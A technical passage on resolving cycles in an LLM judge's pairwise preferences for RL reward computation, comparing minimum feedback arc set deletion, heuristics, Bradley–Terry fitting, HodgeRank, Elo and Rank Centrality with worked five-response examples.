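A developer who treats cycles as noise needs a rule for choosing which judgements to delete. The usual rule is to delete as few as possible while still removing every cycle, which leaves the most data for training.

### The smallest set of deletions

A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose deletion leaves no cycle, and a minimum one is as small as possible. Suppose a judge compares five responses, A to E, and every verdict fits that order except that E beats B. The graph has ten arrows and three cycles:

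- B over C, C over E, E over B
- B over D, D over E, E over B
- B over C, C over D, D over E, E over B

Only the arrow from E to B is in all three cycles, so deleting it is the only way to remove them with a single deletion. The remaining arrows are consistent with just one ranking: A, B, C, D, E.

Real preference graphs can have a similar structure. When Hu and colleagues pooled the verdicts of three small judges on ten answers to a programming problem, the graph contained several cycles, and deleting the arrow from answer 4 to answer 3 removed them all. They say no other single deletion would have worked, but deleting the arrow from answer 9 to answer 4 would also break the three cycles they list.

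Finding a minimum feedback arc set is the same problem as finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgements. Any ranking puts the responses in a line from best to worst, so each arrow points either forward or backward along the line. The backward arrows form a feedback arc set, because a path of forward arrows can't return to its start. Conversely, after a program deletes any feedback arc set, the remaining arrows agree with at least one ranking, and any arrow that points backward in that ranking must be among those deleted. The fewest possible deletions therefore equals the fewest backward arrows in any ranking.

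The ranking with the fewest backward arrows is the Kemeny ranking. Kemeny's original rule combined several people's complete rankings into the one that disagreed with them on the fewest pairs in total. *Kernels for Feedback Arc Set In Tournaments* (2009) treats this rule as a special case of the weighted problem described below, in which deleting some arrows counts more than deleting others.

Five responses have 120 possible orders. In the example, one order has a single backward arrow, seven have two, 17 have three, and the other 95 have at least four.

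### Why fewer deletions means a more likely ranking

The rule has a statistical justification if each verdict has the same independent chance *q* of being wrong, with *q* below one half. Each extra disagreement between the verdicts and a ranking multiplies the probability of those verdicts, if that ranking is the true one, by *q*/(1 − *q*), which is one ninth when *q* is 10%. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) points out that the ranking with the fewest disagreements therefore makes the verdicts most likely. *Robust-Sorting and Applications to Ulam-Median* (2025) notes that the model also covers errors that would recur if someone repeated the question, as long as errors on different pairs are independent.

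The Mallows model leads to the same rule when the data are complete rankings instead of pairwise verdicts. It gives the probability of observing a ranking σ when the true ranking is π:

$$P(\sigma \mid \pi) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, d(\sigma, \pi)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

Here *d*, the distance between the two rankings, is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders, β sets how quickly the probability falls with distance, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Given several observed rankings, the most likely true ranking is the one with the smallest total distance from them, called the Kemeny ranking. *Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2009) shows that if a judge makes independent errors and its verdicts happen to contain no cycle, the ranking they form follows the Mallows model with β = log((1 − *q*)/*q*), or about 2.2 at a flip rate of 10%.

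The most likely ranking can still be wrong. If all 120 orders of the five responses were equally likely before the judge gave its verdicts, the order A, B, C, D, E would have the following chances of being correct afterwards.

| Flip rate | A, B, C, D, E is the true order | E really is better than B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 6% |
| 10% | 49% | 22% |

At the higher flip rate, the program has more than a one-in-five chance of deleting a correct verdict, even though there is only one verdict whose deletion alone would remove every cycle. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about how to order neighbors. Four of the seven orders with two backward arrows differ from A, B, C, D, E only by swapping two neighbors, and the judge has compared each of those pairs only once.

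For large groups, Braverman and Mossel prove that the best ranking is still close to the true one. With high probability, the total distance that responses move from their true positions grows only in proportion to *n*, and no response moves more than a multiple of log *n*. *An efficient reduction of ranking to classification* (2007) shows, without any assumption about the errors, that if the judge got *k* pairs wrong, the Kemeny ranking gets at most 2*k* wrong. The true ranking disagrees with the verdicts on *k* pairs, so the Kemeny ranking, which minimizes disagreement with the verdicts, disagrees with them on at most *k*. Adding the judge's own *k* errors gives the limit of 2*k*. The bound therefore allows the repaired ranking to have more errors than the original verdicts.

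### Making confident judgements cost more

If the judge reports how confident it is, the program can minimize the total weight of the deleted arrows instead of their number. Under independent errors, the correct weight for a verdict that is right with probability *p* is its log-odds:

$$w = \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

A verdict with 60% confidence has a weight of 0.41, and one with 95% confidence has a weight of 2.94. A verdict with 50% confidence has a weight of zero, so deleting it adds nothing to the total weight removed.

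Suppose the judge in the five-response example assigns 95% confidence to E beating B, only 60% to B beating C and to B beating D, and 80% to each of its other verdicts. Deleting the arrow from E to B now carries a penalty of 2.94, while deleting the arrows from B to C and from B to D carries a total penalty of 0.81. Those two deletions also remove all three cycles, so the program should choose them. The ranking becomes A, C, D, E, B, and B falls from second place to last.

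In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) measured how often weights change the answer in random tournaments whose log-odds come from two-dimensional vectors. The ranking with the fewest backward arrows did not minimize their total weight in 14.7% of cases with four items, 28.6% with eight and 46.0% with sixteen. These cases are synthetic, so the rates may differ for real judges, but they show that confidence can matter even with only four items.

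The weights are only as reliable as the probabilities used to compute them, so an overconfident judge can protect a wrong verdict from deletion. If the judge instead labels its preferences slight, clear or strong, a developer can measure how often each label agrees with human verdicts and convert that accuracy into a weight. If strong preferences were right 95% of the time and slight ones 60%, deleting seven slight preferences would remove less total weight than deleting one strong preference.

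With several judges, a simpler choice is to add up their scores. Hu and colleagues weight each arrow by the difference between the two responses' scores, summed over the judges. If three judges each cast one vote per pair, a unanimous verdict has a weight of 3 and a 2–1 verdict has a weight of 1. This method gives more weight to verdicts the judges agree on, but unlike log-odds, it treats every judge's vote as equally reliable unless the developer adjusts the scores.

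### Exact search for small groups

The simplest exact method is to try every order and count the backward arrows. Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, each with 28 pairs to check. A program can check them all in a tiny fraction of the time a language model takes to produce the 28 verdicts.

Dynamic programming is faster. It works out the best order for every subset of responses, starting with the smallest, and reuses those results for larger subsets. If *v* comes last in a subset *S*, any arrow from *v* to another member points backward. The lowest cost for the subset is therefore

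$$\text{cost}(S) = \min_{v \in S} \left[ \text{cost}(S \setminus \{v\}) + \sum_{u \in S \setminus \{v\}} w(v \to u) \right]$$

where *w*(*v* → *u*) is the weight of the arrow from *v* to *u*, or zero if there isn't one. In the unweighted example, the subset containing B, C and E has a cost of 1 whichever response comes last, because the three form a cycle. For all five responses, the lowest cost is 1, with E last.

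| Responses | Possible orders | Choices of a last response, over all subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 80 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 5,120 |
| 16 | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 524,288 |
| 64 | 1.3 × 10⁸⁹ | 5.9 × 10²⁰ |

Liu, Chen and Yan found that this method took 57 microseconds for six items and 0.44 seconds for 18. Interpolating between those times gives an estimate of a fraction of a millisecond for eight responses.

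A program can save more work by searching each strongly connected component separately. In the five-response example, A forms a component by itself, which leaves 24 orders of B, C, D and E to check.

Groups of eight responses are small enough to solve the minimum feedback arc set problem by exact search. The problem is NP-hard, even for tournaments, and papers on preference cycles often give this as the reason for using an approximation. NP-hardness means that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of responses, unless P = NP. This limit describes how the work grows as groups get larger, so it doesn't rule out exact search on small groups.

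An early version of *Taming the Judge*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, proposes exhaustive search for groups of up to ten responses and a heuristic for larger groups. A later version describes an implementation that uses the heuristic, and notes that the heuristic doesn't guarantee the best answer. For groups of up to ten, the heuristic saves negligible time and can delete the wrong verdicts.

### The Eades–Lin–Smyth heuristic

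The heuristic comes from Eades, Lin and Smyth (1993), in *A fast and effective heuristic for the feedback arc set problem*. It builds a ranking from both ends and then deletes the backward arrows. Hu and colleagues use it in these steps:

1. If a response has no outgoing arrows, remove it and place it at the bottom of the ranking, above any responses already there. Repeat while such a response exists.
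2. If a response has no incoming arrows, remove it and place it at the top, below any responses already there. Repeat while such a response exists.
3. If responses remain, remove the one with the most net wins against the others still in the graph, and place it next from the top.
4. Return to the first step until the graph is empty.

In the five-response example, every response has at least one win, so nothing goes to the bottom at first. A has no losses, so it goes first. Among the remaining four, B and C each have two wins and one loss, a net of +1, while D and E each have a net of −1. The heuristic has no rule for choosing between B and C.

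If the program chooses B, the remaining responses C, D and E contain no cycle. The ranking is A, B, C, D, E, and the program deletes only the arrow from E to B. If it chooses C instead, the remaining responses B, D and E form a cycle. All three have net wins of zero, so the program has to break another tie.

| Response chosen after C | Final ranking | Arrows deleted |
|---|---|---|
| B | A, C, B, D, E | B to C, E to B |
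| D | A, C, D, E, B | B to C, B to D |
| E | A, C, E, B, D | B to C, D to E |

Choosing C therefore always means deleting two verdicts instead of one. In the last two rows, the program deletes two verdicts that fit the original order and keeps the one that contradicts it. Many implementations break ties by taking the first response in a list, so the outcome can depend on the order in which the program stored the responses.

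A final check can repair some of these mistakes. In *Effective Heuristics for Finding Small Minimal Feedback Arc Set*, Cavallaro, Cutello and Pavone aim for sets that are minimal, meaning that no deleted arrow can be restored without creating a cycle. The set in the table's first row isn't minimal, because the arrow from B to C can be restored without creating a cycle, which leaves only the single best deletion. The other two sets are minimal but twice as large as necessary, so a minimal set isn't always the smallest possible.

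Hu and colleagues define their problem in terms of total weight, but the pseudocode in their appendix counts arrows. A program that uses weighted arrows should replace net wins with outgoing weight minus incoming weight, which would also break many of the ties.

The heuristic's main advantage is speed, since its running time is proportional to the number of arrows. It is also guaranteed to delete at most *m*/2 − *n*/6 of the *m* arrows. For the five-response example, that allows up to four deletions when one is enough, so the guarantee is of little use for small groups.

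### Approximations for larger groups

Groups of 64 responses, as in the original GRPO experiments, are too large for dynamic programming if most of the responses fall in one component. Several other methods can rank them.

The simplest method is to sort by wins. In the example, A has four wins, B and C have two each, and D and E have one each. Depending on how the program breaks the two ties, it deletes one, two or three arrows. For tournaments, this method never deletes more than a constant multiple of the minimum. But Braverman and Mossel note that under independent errors, its ranking is likely to disagree with more judgements than the true ranking does, by a margin that grows almost as fast as *n*^1.5.

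KwikSort works like the sorting algorithm quicksort. It picks a response at random, puts the responses that beat it above it and those that lose to it below, then repeats this within each group. In the example, starting with C or D leads to one deletion, and starting with B or E leads to two. If it starts with A, the number depends on the next round. KwikSort therefore deletes one arrow half the time and two arrows half the time. Running it ten times and keeping the result with the fewest deletions would miss the minimum about once in a thousand attempts.

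KwikSort creates a backward arrow only when the two responses it connects form a three-way cycle with the response KwikSort chose at random. *Apply Sorting Algorithms to FAST Problem* (2019) credits Ailon, Charikar and Newman with proving that, in a tournament, KwikSort deletes at most three times the minimum number of arrows in expectation.

Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy found a scheme that, for any positive ε, produces a ranking with at most 1 + ε times the fewest possible backward arrows. Its running time is polynomial in the number of responses but, as Braverman and Mossel point out, doubly exponential in 1/ε. The scheme is important in theory, but its running time makes it a poor choice for a training loop.

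| Method | Deletions in the five-response example | Guarantee for tournaments |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 1 | The minimum |
| Eades–Lin–Smyth | 1 or 2 | At most *m*/2 − *n*/6 arrows |
| Sorting by wins | 1, 2 or 3 | A constant multiple of the minimum |
| KwikSort | 1 or 2 | Three times the minimum, on average |
| Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy | 1, if ε is below 1 | 1 + ε times the minimum |

The last three guarantees require a verdict on every pair. If the judge declares ties or some pairs are never compared, the graph is no longer a tournament and the problem becomes harder. *Apply Sorting Algorithms to FAST Problem* reports that, for general graphs, even guaranteeing a result within 1.36 times the minimum is NP-hard. Stronger guarantees are available when the data are several complete rankings. *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) lists methods with factors of 8/5, 11/7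 and 4/3.

Large groups can also be easier to handle than their size suggests if the judge makes few errors. Karpinski and Schudy (2010), in *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation*, give an exact algorithm whose running time is exponential only in the square root of the minimum number of deletions. Among 64 responses, a flip rate of 2% would produce about 40 wrong verdicts, and the square root of 40 is 6.3. But the theorem leaves unspecified the constant that multiplies this number in the exponent, so a developer can't use it to predict the running time. Braverman and Mossel prove that when errors are random, a program can usually find the best ranking in polynomial time. Their bound isn't practical either, because at a flip rate of 10% the exponent of *n* is about 39 times an unspecified constant.

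One special case has a fast exact solution for weighted arrows. If the log-odds come from a general preference model with two-dimensional vectors, Liu, Chen and Yan's algorithm, CloseSort, finds the best ranking by sorting the vectors by angle:

1. Add up all the vectors and reverse the direction of the sum.
2. Starting from this new direction, sweep counterclockwise through a full turn.
3. Rank the responses in the order in which the sweep reaches their vectors.

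This works because the vectors and the reverse of their sum form the sides of a closed polygon. The total weight of the forward arrows minus that of the backward arrows is twice the polygon's signed area, and sorting the sides by angle makes that area as large as possible. For 18 items, CloseSort took 52 microseconds.

Liu, Chen and Yan also tested their algorithm on real judges, after approximating the log-odds with two-dimensional vectors. They used 3,600 groups, each with seven language models, one judge and five questions. Of these, 1,249 contained a three-way cycle. The judges had scored each response separately, so the cycles came from pooling results over the five questions. In the groups with cycles, sorting by wins exceeded the minimum deleted weight by an average of 3.5% of the total weight. CloseSort reduced this excess to 2.8%. Exact search is feasible with seven items and would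 have reduced it to zero.

### When several deletions are equally good

An exact search always finds the fewest deletions, but several sets of deletions may be that small, as in a three-way cycle. The Mallows model doesn't help to choose between them. If three people rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each of those rankings has a total distance of 4 from the data, and the other three rankings each have a distance of 5.

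Deleting one of the three judgements in a cycle at random is more likely to remove a correct judgement than a wrong one. If errors are independent and the flip rate is 10%, the deleted judgement is wrong only 37% of the time. At a flip rate of 2%, the figure is 34%, because the cycle almost certainly came from a single error, and a random deletion has a one-in-three chance of removing it.

Such ties are common in small groups. A single wrong verdict on two responses that are two places apart in the true ranking creates one three-way cycle. If the responses are further apart, the wrong verdict creates several cycles, and deleting it is the only best solution. Among the pairs that can create a cycle, the share that are two places apart is 2/(*n* − 1), which is two thirds for four responses and 29% for eight. The share will be higher if the judge mostly confuses responses of similar quality.

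A program should therefore check whether the best solution is unique. Dynamic programming can do this by storing the number of best orders for each subset along with the lowest objective value. If the judgements have weights, these will often break the tie. For example, if the judge is 90% confident in A over B, 85% in B over C and 60% in C over A, deleting the third judgement removes the least weight. Without weights, averaging the net wins over the three possible deletions leaves A, B and C tied again.

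### Deleting or reversing

A program could reverse a suspicious arrow instead of deleting it. Eades, Lin and Smyth define a feedback arc set as a set of arrows whose reversal removes every cycle. Reversing or deleting the arrows in any minimal set removes every cycle, but the results can differ when the set is not minimal. For example, deleting all three arrows of a three-way cycle removes the cycle, while reversing all three only changes its direction.

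In the five-response example, deletion and reversal give the same ranking, but reversal supports it more strongly. Deletion treats B and E as if the judge had never compared them, though the verdicts on C and D still place B higher. Reversal adds a verdict that B beats E, which increases the gap between their net wins.

Whether reversing a verdict is justified depends on how likely it is to be wrong. At a flip rate of 10%, the verdict for E over B has a 78% chance of being wrong, so the reversed verdict would probably be right. A verdict chosen at random from a plain three-way cycle has only a 37% chance of being wrong, so reversing it would usually replace a correct verdict with a false one. Deletion is the safer default because deleting a correct verdict only removes information.

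Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared policies trained after deleting judgements with policies trained after reversing them. On Arena-Hard, policies scored 51.6 with random deletion, 51.0 with random reversal, and 52.9 with their own method, which uses the Eades–Lin–Smyth heuristic. They conclude that discarding a doubtful judgement is better than reversing it. But the gap between random deletion and random reversal is smaller than the standard deviation of about 1 point across five runs. The reversal program also picked a random judgement from each cycle it found, so the experiment didn't test reversing the judgements in a minimum feedback arc set.

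### Whether the deleted judgements are really wrong

The case for minimum deletion is that wrong arrows tend to lie on more cycles than correct ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues support this by counting three-way cycles, assuming that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge wrongly prefers the worse of two responses, any response whose true quality is between theirs forms a cycle with them whenever the judge compares it correctly with both. A correct arrow can be part of a cycle only if the judge has made an error elsewhere in that cycle.

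The expected number of three-way cycles containing an arrow depends on *d*, the difference between the two responses' positions in the true ranking, so neighbors have *d* = 1. A wrong arrow lies on an average of (*d* − 1)(1 − *q*)² + (*n* − 1 − *d*)*q*(1 − *q*) three-way cycles. For a correct arrow, *q*² replaces (1 − *q*)² in the first term. The table gives the results for *n* = 8 responses and a flip rate of *q* = 10%.

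| Places apart | Cycles through a wrong arrow | Cycles through a correct arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 4.86 | 0.06 |

Cycle counts make serious errors easy to spot, but not errors between neighbors in the ranking. Liu, Zhang and colleagues state that wrong judgements lie on more cycles than correct ones at any distance in the ranking, which isn't true for neighbors. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and a quarter of those are neighbors, so if errors fall on pairs at random, cycle counts don't help find a quarter of the errors.

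They tested the idea in a simulation with groups of eight to twelve responses and flip rates from 10% to 30%, running 1,000 trials for each of 25 combinations of group size and flip rate. On average, 85.2% of the arrows that the Eades–Lin–Smyth heuristic deleted were errors, compared with 20.1% of all arrows. The share of deleted arrows that were errors rose from 76.3% for groups of eight to 91.6% for groups of twelve. It also rose as the judge became more reliable, from 79.1% at a flip rate of 30% to 89.4% at 15%, before falling slightly to 87.7% at 10%.

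The simulation shows that the heuristic is far better than random deletion when its assumptions hold, but the share of errors it found isn't reported. The same paper says elsewhere that 50–70% of deleted arrows are errors in practice, without explaining the difference. The simulated flip rates are also much higher than the 2% or 3% that would explain many published cycle rates. When errors are that rare, most cycles come from a single wrong verdict. If that verdict is equally likely to affect any pair that can create a cycle, and ties are broken at random, an exact search would delete the right arrow about 81% of the time for eight responses. For four responses, the figure is only 56%.

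The assumption of independent errors matters more than any of these details, because a judge's errors often have a common cause. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to choose between first names in pairs. For four of the models, names that start with a vowel beat names that don't about three quarters of the time. A judge with a similar bias toward some feature of a response would overrate that response in every comparison.

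Suppose the true order of five responses, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, E, but the judge overrates a feature of E. It wrongly prefers E to A, B and C, and correctly prefers D to E. Every cycle in this graph passes through the arrow from D to E, the only arrow into E. The minimum feedback arc set is therefore the only correct judgement about E. Deleting it puts E first and raises the number of wrongly ordered pairs from three to four. Ranking the responses by number of wins, without deleting anything, would have left A and E tied.

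## Scoring responses without deleting anything

Deleting judgements can remove the only correct one about a response, as happened with the overrated response E in the last example. The alternative is to keep every judgement and compute the scores that best fit them all, even though some contradict each other. Sports leagues, taste tests and elections also produce contradictory pairwise results, so statisticians worked out several ways to do this long before language models existed.

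The plain three-way cycle and the five-response graph from the earlier sections are enough to compare the methods. In the five-response graph, E beats B, but every other verdict fits the order A, B, C, D, E.

### Net wins and win rates

If the judge compares every pair of *n* responses once and calls no ties, a response with *w* wins has *n* − 1 − *w* losses. Its two simplest scores are

$$\text{net wins} = 2w - (n-1), \qquad \text{win rate} = \frac{w}{n-1}$$

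Both scores increase linearly with *w*. GRPO's standardization removes differences in scale and offset, so both give the same advantages.

In the three-way cycle, every response has net wins of 0 and an advantage of 0. In the five-response graph, A, B, C, D and E have net wins of 4, 0, 0, −2 and −2. If E had lost to B, they would have been 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. E's win over B therefore lowers B's net wins by two, raises E's by two, and does not change the other three. Deleting that verdict reverses half of each change, giving 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3. This restores the full order, whereas keeping the verdict leaves B tied with C and D tied with E.

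### HodgeRank

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, look for scores whose differences come as close as possible to the judgements. Let *Y*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the judge prefers response *i* to response *j* and −1 if it prefers *j*, and let *w*ᵢⱼ be the number of times it compared them. HodgeRank chooses the scores *s* that minimize

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\,\big(s_i - s_j - Y_{ij}\big)^2$$

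This is ordinary least squares, so a program only has to solve *n* linear equations. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and the usual choice is to make the scores sum to zero. When the judge has compared every pair once, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$n\,s_i = \sum_{j \neq i} Y_{ij}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s_i = \frac{\text{net wins of } i}{n}$$

In a complete round without ties, HodgeRank gives the same advantages as the win rate. Its scores for the five-response graph are 0.8, 0, 0, −0.4 and −0.4.

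HodgeRank also measures how much of the data its scores explain, by splitting the judgements into differences between scores and a cyclic remainder, in which the flow into each response equals the flow out. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the total variation. In the three-way cycle, all the scores are 0 and the remainder accounts for all 3 units of variation (one per judgement). In the five-response graph, the scores explain 4.8 of the 10 units and leave 5.2. The verdict for E over B contributes 1.96 of that remainder, more than any other, because the scores put B ahead by 0.4 and the judge put E ahead by 1. HodgeRank can thus identify the same suspicious verdict as the minimum feedback arc set without deleting it.

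With yes-or-no judgements, the remainder can be above zero even when the judgements are consistent, so it doesn't measure the amount of contradiction. If all five responses fit the order A, B, C, D, E, the scores are 0.8, 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.8, and they explain only 8 of the 10 units. The judge records A over B, B over C and A over C as 1 each, but scores that put A ahead of B by 1 and B ahead of C by 1 must put A ahead of C by 2. Jiang and colleagues measure this mismatch with the curl, the sum of the judgements around a triangle, which is 3 for a three-way cycle and 1 for a consistent triple.

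For a complete round, the correction is simple. If *c* is the number of three-way cycles, rearranging the formula that counts them gives

$$\text{explained variation} = \frac{n^2 - 1}{3} - \frac{8c}{n}$$

The first term is the amount a perfect order explains, which is 80% of the total for five responses, 75% for eight, and close to two thirds for large groups. Each three-way cycle subtracts 8/*n* from it. The five-response graph has two of these cycles, so the explained amount is 8 − 3.2 = 4.8. If a developer takes the unexplained amount and subtracts what a perfect order would leave unexplained, the result carries the same information as a count of three-way cycles.

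The split is more useful when the data are averages over many judgements. Jiang and colleagues ranked six films from Netflix ratings, using the share of viewers who rated one film above another. The cyclic remainder was 30% of the variation. In two triangles containing *Witness* and *October Sky*, the cyclic part was about four times the gap between the two films' scores, and their order changed from one ranking method to another. The same check makes the order of B and D doubtful in the five-response graph, because B's score is only 0.4 higher than D's, while each arrow in the cycle (B over D, D over E, E over B) carries a cyclic flow of 1.

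If some comparisons are missing, the remainder can also include longer cycles that checking every triangle would miss. Jiang and colleagues call this the harmonic part, and it is always zero when the judge has compared every pair.

### Fitting the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning. Fitting it means choosing the scores under which the observed verdicts are most likely. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives a simple procedure that goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. It works with strengths π = e^*s*, so that *i* beats *j* with probability π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*):

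1. Give every response the same positive strength.
2. Replace each strength using the formula below, where *W*ᵢ is the number of wins and *N*ᵢⱼ the number of comparisons between *i* and *j*.
3. Rescale the strengths so that they sum to 1, and repeat until they stop changing.

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} N_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}$$

At the solution, each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number (Butler and Whelan, 2000, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*). In a complete round, the fit therefore ranks responses by wins and gives equal scores to responses with equal wins. If *i* is stronger than *k*, it has a better chance than *k* against every third response and a better than even chance against *k* itself, so its expected wins, and therefore its actual wins, are higher. In the three-way cycle, every response has one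 win, so all the strengths are equal and every predicted probability is one half.

Surprisingly, the fit fails when the judge is consistent. Suppose the responses fall into two groups, and the first group won every comparison between them. Hunter explains that each time we double all the strengths in the first group, the verdicts become more likely, so no finite scores are best. Finite best scores exist only if the responses cannot be divided this way, which means the graph is strongly connected.

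Butler and Whelan show that when the graph is not strongly connected, the gaps between scores are finite only within a strongly connected component. Between a component and one it can reach along the arrows, the gap is infinite and the predicted probability is 1. In the five-response graph, A never loses, so its score is infinitely far above the rest. B, C, D and E form a component in which B and C have two wins each and D and E have one. The fit gives B and C three times the strength of D and E, a gap in score of log 3, or 1.10.

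If the program now deletes the verdict for E over B, the graph becomes acyclic, each response forms its own component, and every gap becomes infinite, including those that were finite before. The same is true of any acyclic graph with two or more responses, so deleting every cycle to prepare the data for an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit guarantees that the fit has no finite solution.

Good judges cause the same problem even when nothing is deleted. The graph is strongly connected only if the truly best response loses at least once and the truly worst wins at least once. With eight responses and a judge that flips each comparison independently 2% of the time, both happen in only about 3% of groups. On nearly every prompt, the scores would grow until the program reached its iteration limit.

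The remedy is regularization, which pulls scores slightly toward zero. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, gives each response two fictitious games against an opponent of average strength, one won and one lost. These games always make the graph strongly connected. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) does the same by adjusting the table of wins and losses. Wu and colleagues instead add a penalty proportional to the sum of squared scores.

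With Newman's fictitious games, three responses in perfect order get scores of 0.91, 0 and −0.91, so each has a 71% chance of beating the next. The verdicts alone would push that percentage to 100%. The strength of the regularization determines how far below 100% it stays, so it isn't evidence of how close the responses are. GRPO's standardization removes much of this arbitrariness because it discards the overall scale of the scores.

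Newman also gives a faster version of Zermelo's procedure. In simulations with 1,000 players, it needed an average of 12 iterations, compared with 1,270 for Zermelo's. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) also suggests that Newman's version is more efficient. Either is fast enough for a group of eight responses.

### Elo ratings

The Elo system, familiar from chess, uses the same model but processes one result at a time. After *i* plays *j*, its rating changes by

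$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K\left(S_i - \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}\right)$$

where *S*ᵢ is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of the step. The fraction is the expected result, so an unexpected win earns more points than an expected one. The loser gives up as many points as the winner gains.

Suppose the three responses in a cycle each start at 1500, *K* is 32, and the program processes A over B, then B over C, then C over A.

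| After | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 1516.0 | 1484.0 | 1500.0 |
| B beats C | 1516.0 | 1500.7 | 1483.3 |
| C beats A | 1498.5 | 1500.7 | 1500.8 |

The final ratings differ by only about two points, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which is also tiny, so the advantages become −1.41, 0.69 and 0.72. Training then pushes the policy strongly away from A only because of the order of the updates. Whichever response wins the last comparison ends with the highest rating, and the one it beats ends with the lowest.

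Averaging the ratings over all six orders makes the three responses equal again. A simpler solution is to calculate every update from the starting ratings before applying any of them. Each win then adds 16 points and each loss subtracts 16, so a response's final rating is its starting rating plus 16 times its net wins. Sequential updates make sense for chess players, whose strength changes over the years. Finished responses don't change between comparisons, so a developer has little reason to update their ratings sequentially.

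### Rank Centrality

Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, score responses by following a random walk on the preference graph:

1. Start at any response.
2. Pick one of the responses the judge compared with it, each with probability 1/*d*, where *d* is the largest number of opponents any response has. If probability is left over, stay put for this step.
3. Move to the chosen response with probability equal to the share of comparisons it won against the current one. Otherwise stay.
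4. Repeat. The score of a response is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run.

The walk tends to move from losers to winners, so a response scores well if it beats many others or if it beats responses that score well themselves. In the three-way cycle, the walk circles through the responses and spends a third of its time at each.

With only one verdict per pair, the basic version can't rank the responses below an unbeaten one. In the five-response graph, A never loses, so the walk can't leave A once it gets there, and A scores 1 while the other four score 0. The same happens in any complete round with an unbeaten response, including every acyclic one. Negahban and colleagues suggest a regularized version that adds one imaginary win for each side of every comparison, so a single verdict moves the walk toward the winner with probability 2/3 and toward the loser with probability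 1/3.

The regularized scores for A to E are 0.333, 0.190, 0.185, 0.144 and 0.149. Unlike the previous methods, this one separates responses with equal numbers of wins. It ranks E above D because E's one win was over B, a stronger opponent than the one D beat. The minimum deletion rule treats that verdict as a mistake. If it was one, Rank Centrality has given extra weight to an error. Wins over strong opponents are good evidence when the judge is reliable, but a judge's errors also look like surprising wins.

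### Tiers

The most cautious method treats all responses in a strongly connected component as tied, as Agrawal and colleagues do for search results. It orders the components by following the arrows between them and gives every response in a component the same score.

The three-way cycle becomes a single tier, so its members tie, as they do under net wins. In the five-response graph, A has its own tier and B, C, D and E share the other. One odd verdict has erased the distinction between B and C, which each won two of their three comparisons within the tier, and D and E, which each won one.

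In a complete round, sorting responses by win rate keeps the tiers in order, because each response beats everything in the tiers below it and so has more wins than any response there. Sorting also adds distinctions within each tier. Tiers alone are better only if those distinctions are likely to be noise, which they usually aren't when the judge's errors are rare and scattered.

The table gives the group-relative advantages for the five-response graph. For tiers, A has a reward of 1 and the others 0.

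| Method | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net wins, win rate or HodgeRank | 1.83 | 0 | 0 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| Bradley–Terry with fictitious games | 1.85 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Regularized Rank Centrality | 1.93 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.82 | −0.74 |
| Tiers | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Net wins after deleting E over B | 1.63 | 0.41 | 0 | −0.82 | −1.22 |

The first two rows are nearly identical, so fitting a Bradley–Terry model to this complete round gains almost nothing over counting wins. Deletion changes the advantages of B and E much more than switching between those two methods does. Liu, Zhang and colleagues included HodgeRank, Rank Centrality and a maximum-likelihood fit among the alternatives to their deletion method.

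### When the choice of method matters

The methods differ more when some comparisons are missing. Suppose a sorting program has collected only A over B, B over C and C over D. B and C each have one win and one loss, so their win rates tie, although the judge preferred B to C. HodgeRank recovers the order with scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the regularized Bradley–Terry fit recovers it with scores of 0.74, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.74.

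Comparing the same pairs more times doesn't fix this weakness of win rates. Negahban and colleagues simulated 400 items, each compared with about 60 others, with outcomes that followed the Bradley–Terry model. As the number of comparisons per pair grew, the errors of Rank Centrality and the Bradley–Terry fit shrank toward zero. The win rate stayed wrong because an item that faced strong opponents looked weaker than it was. This matters for knock-out brackets and Swiss-style rounds.

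Adjusting for opponents is risky when a response has very few comparisons. In Negahban and colleagues' ranking of 83 racing drivers, Rank Centrality without regularization gave first and second place to two drivers who had each entered only one race.

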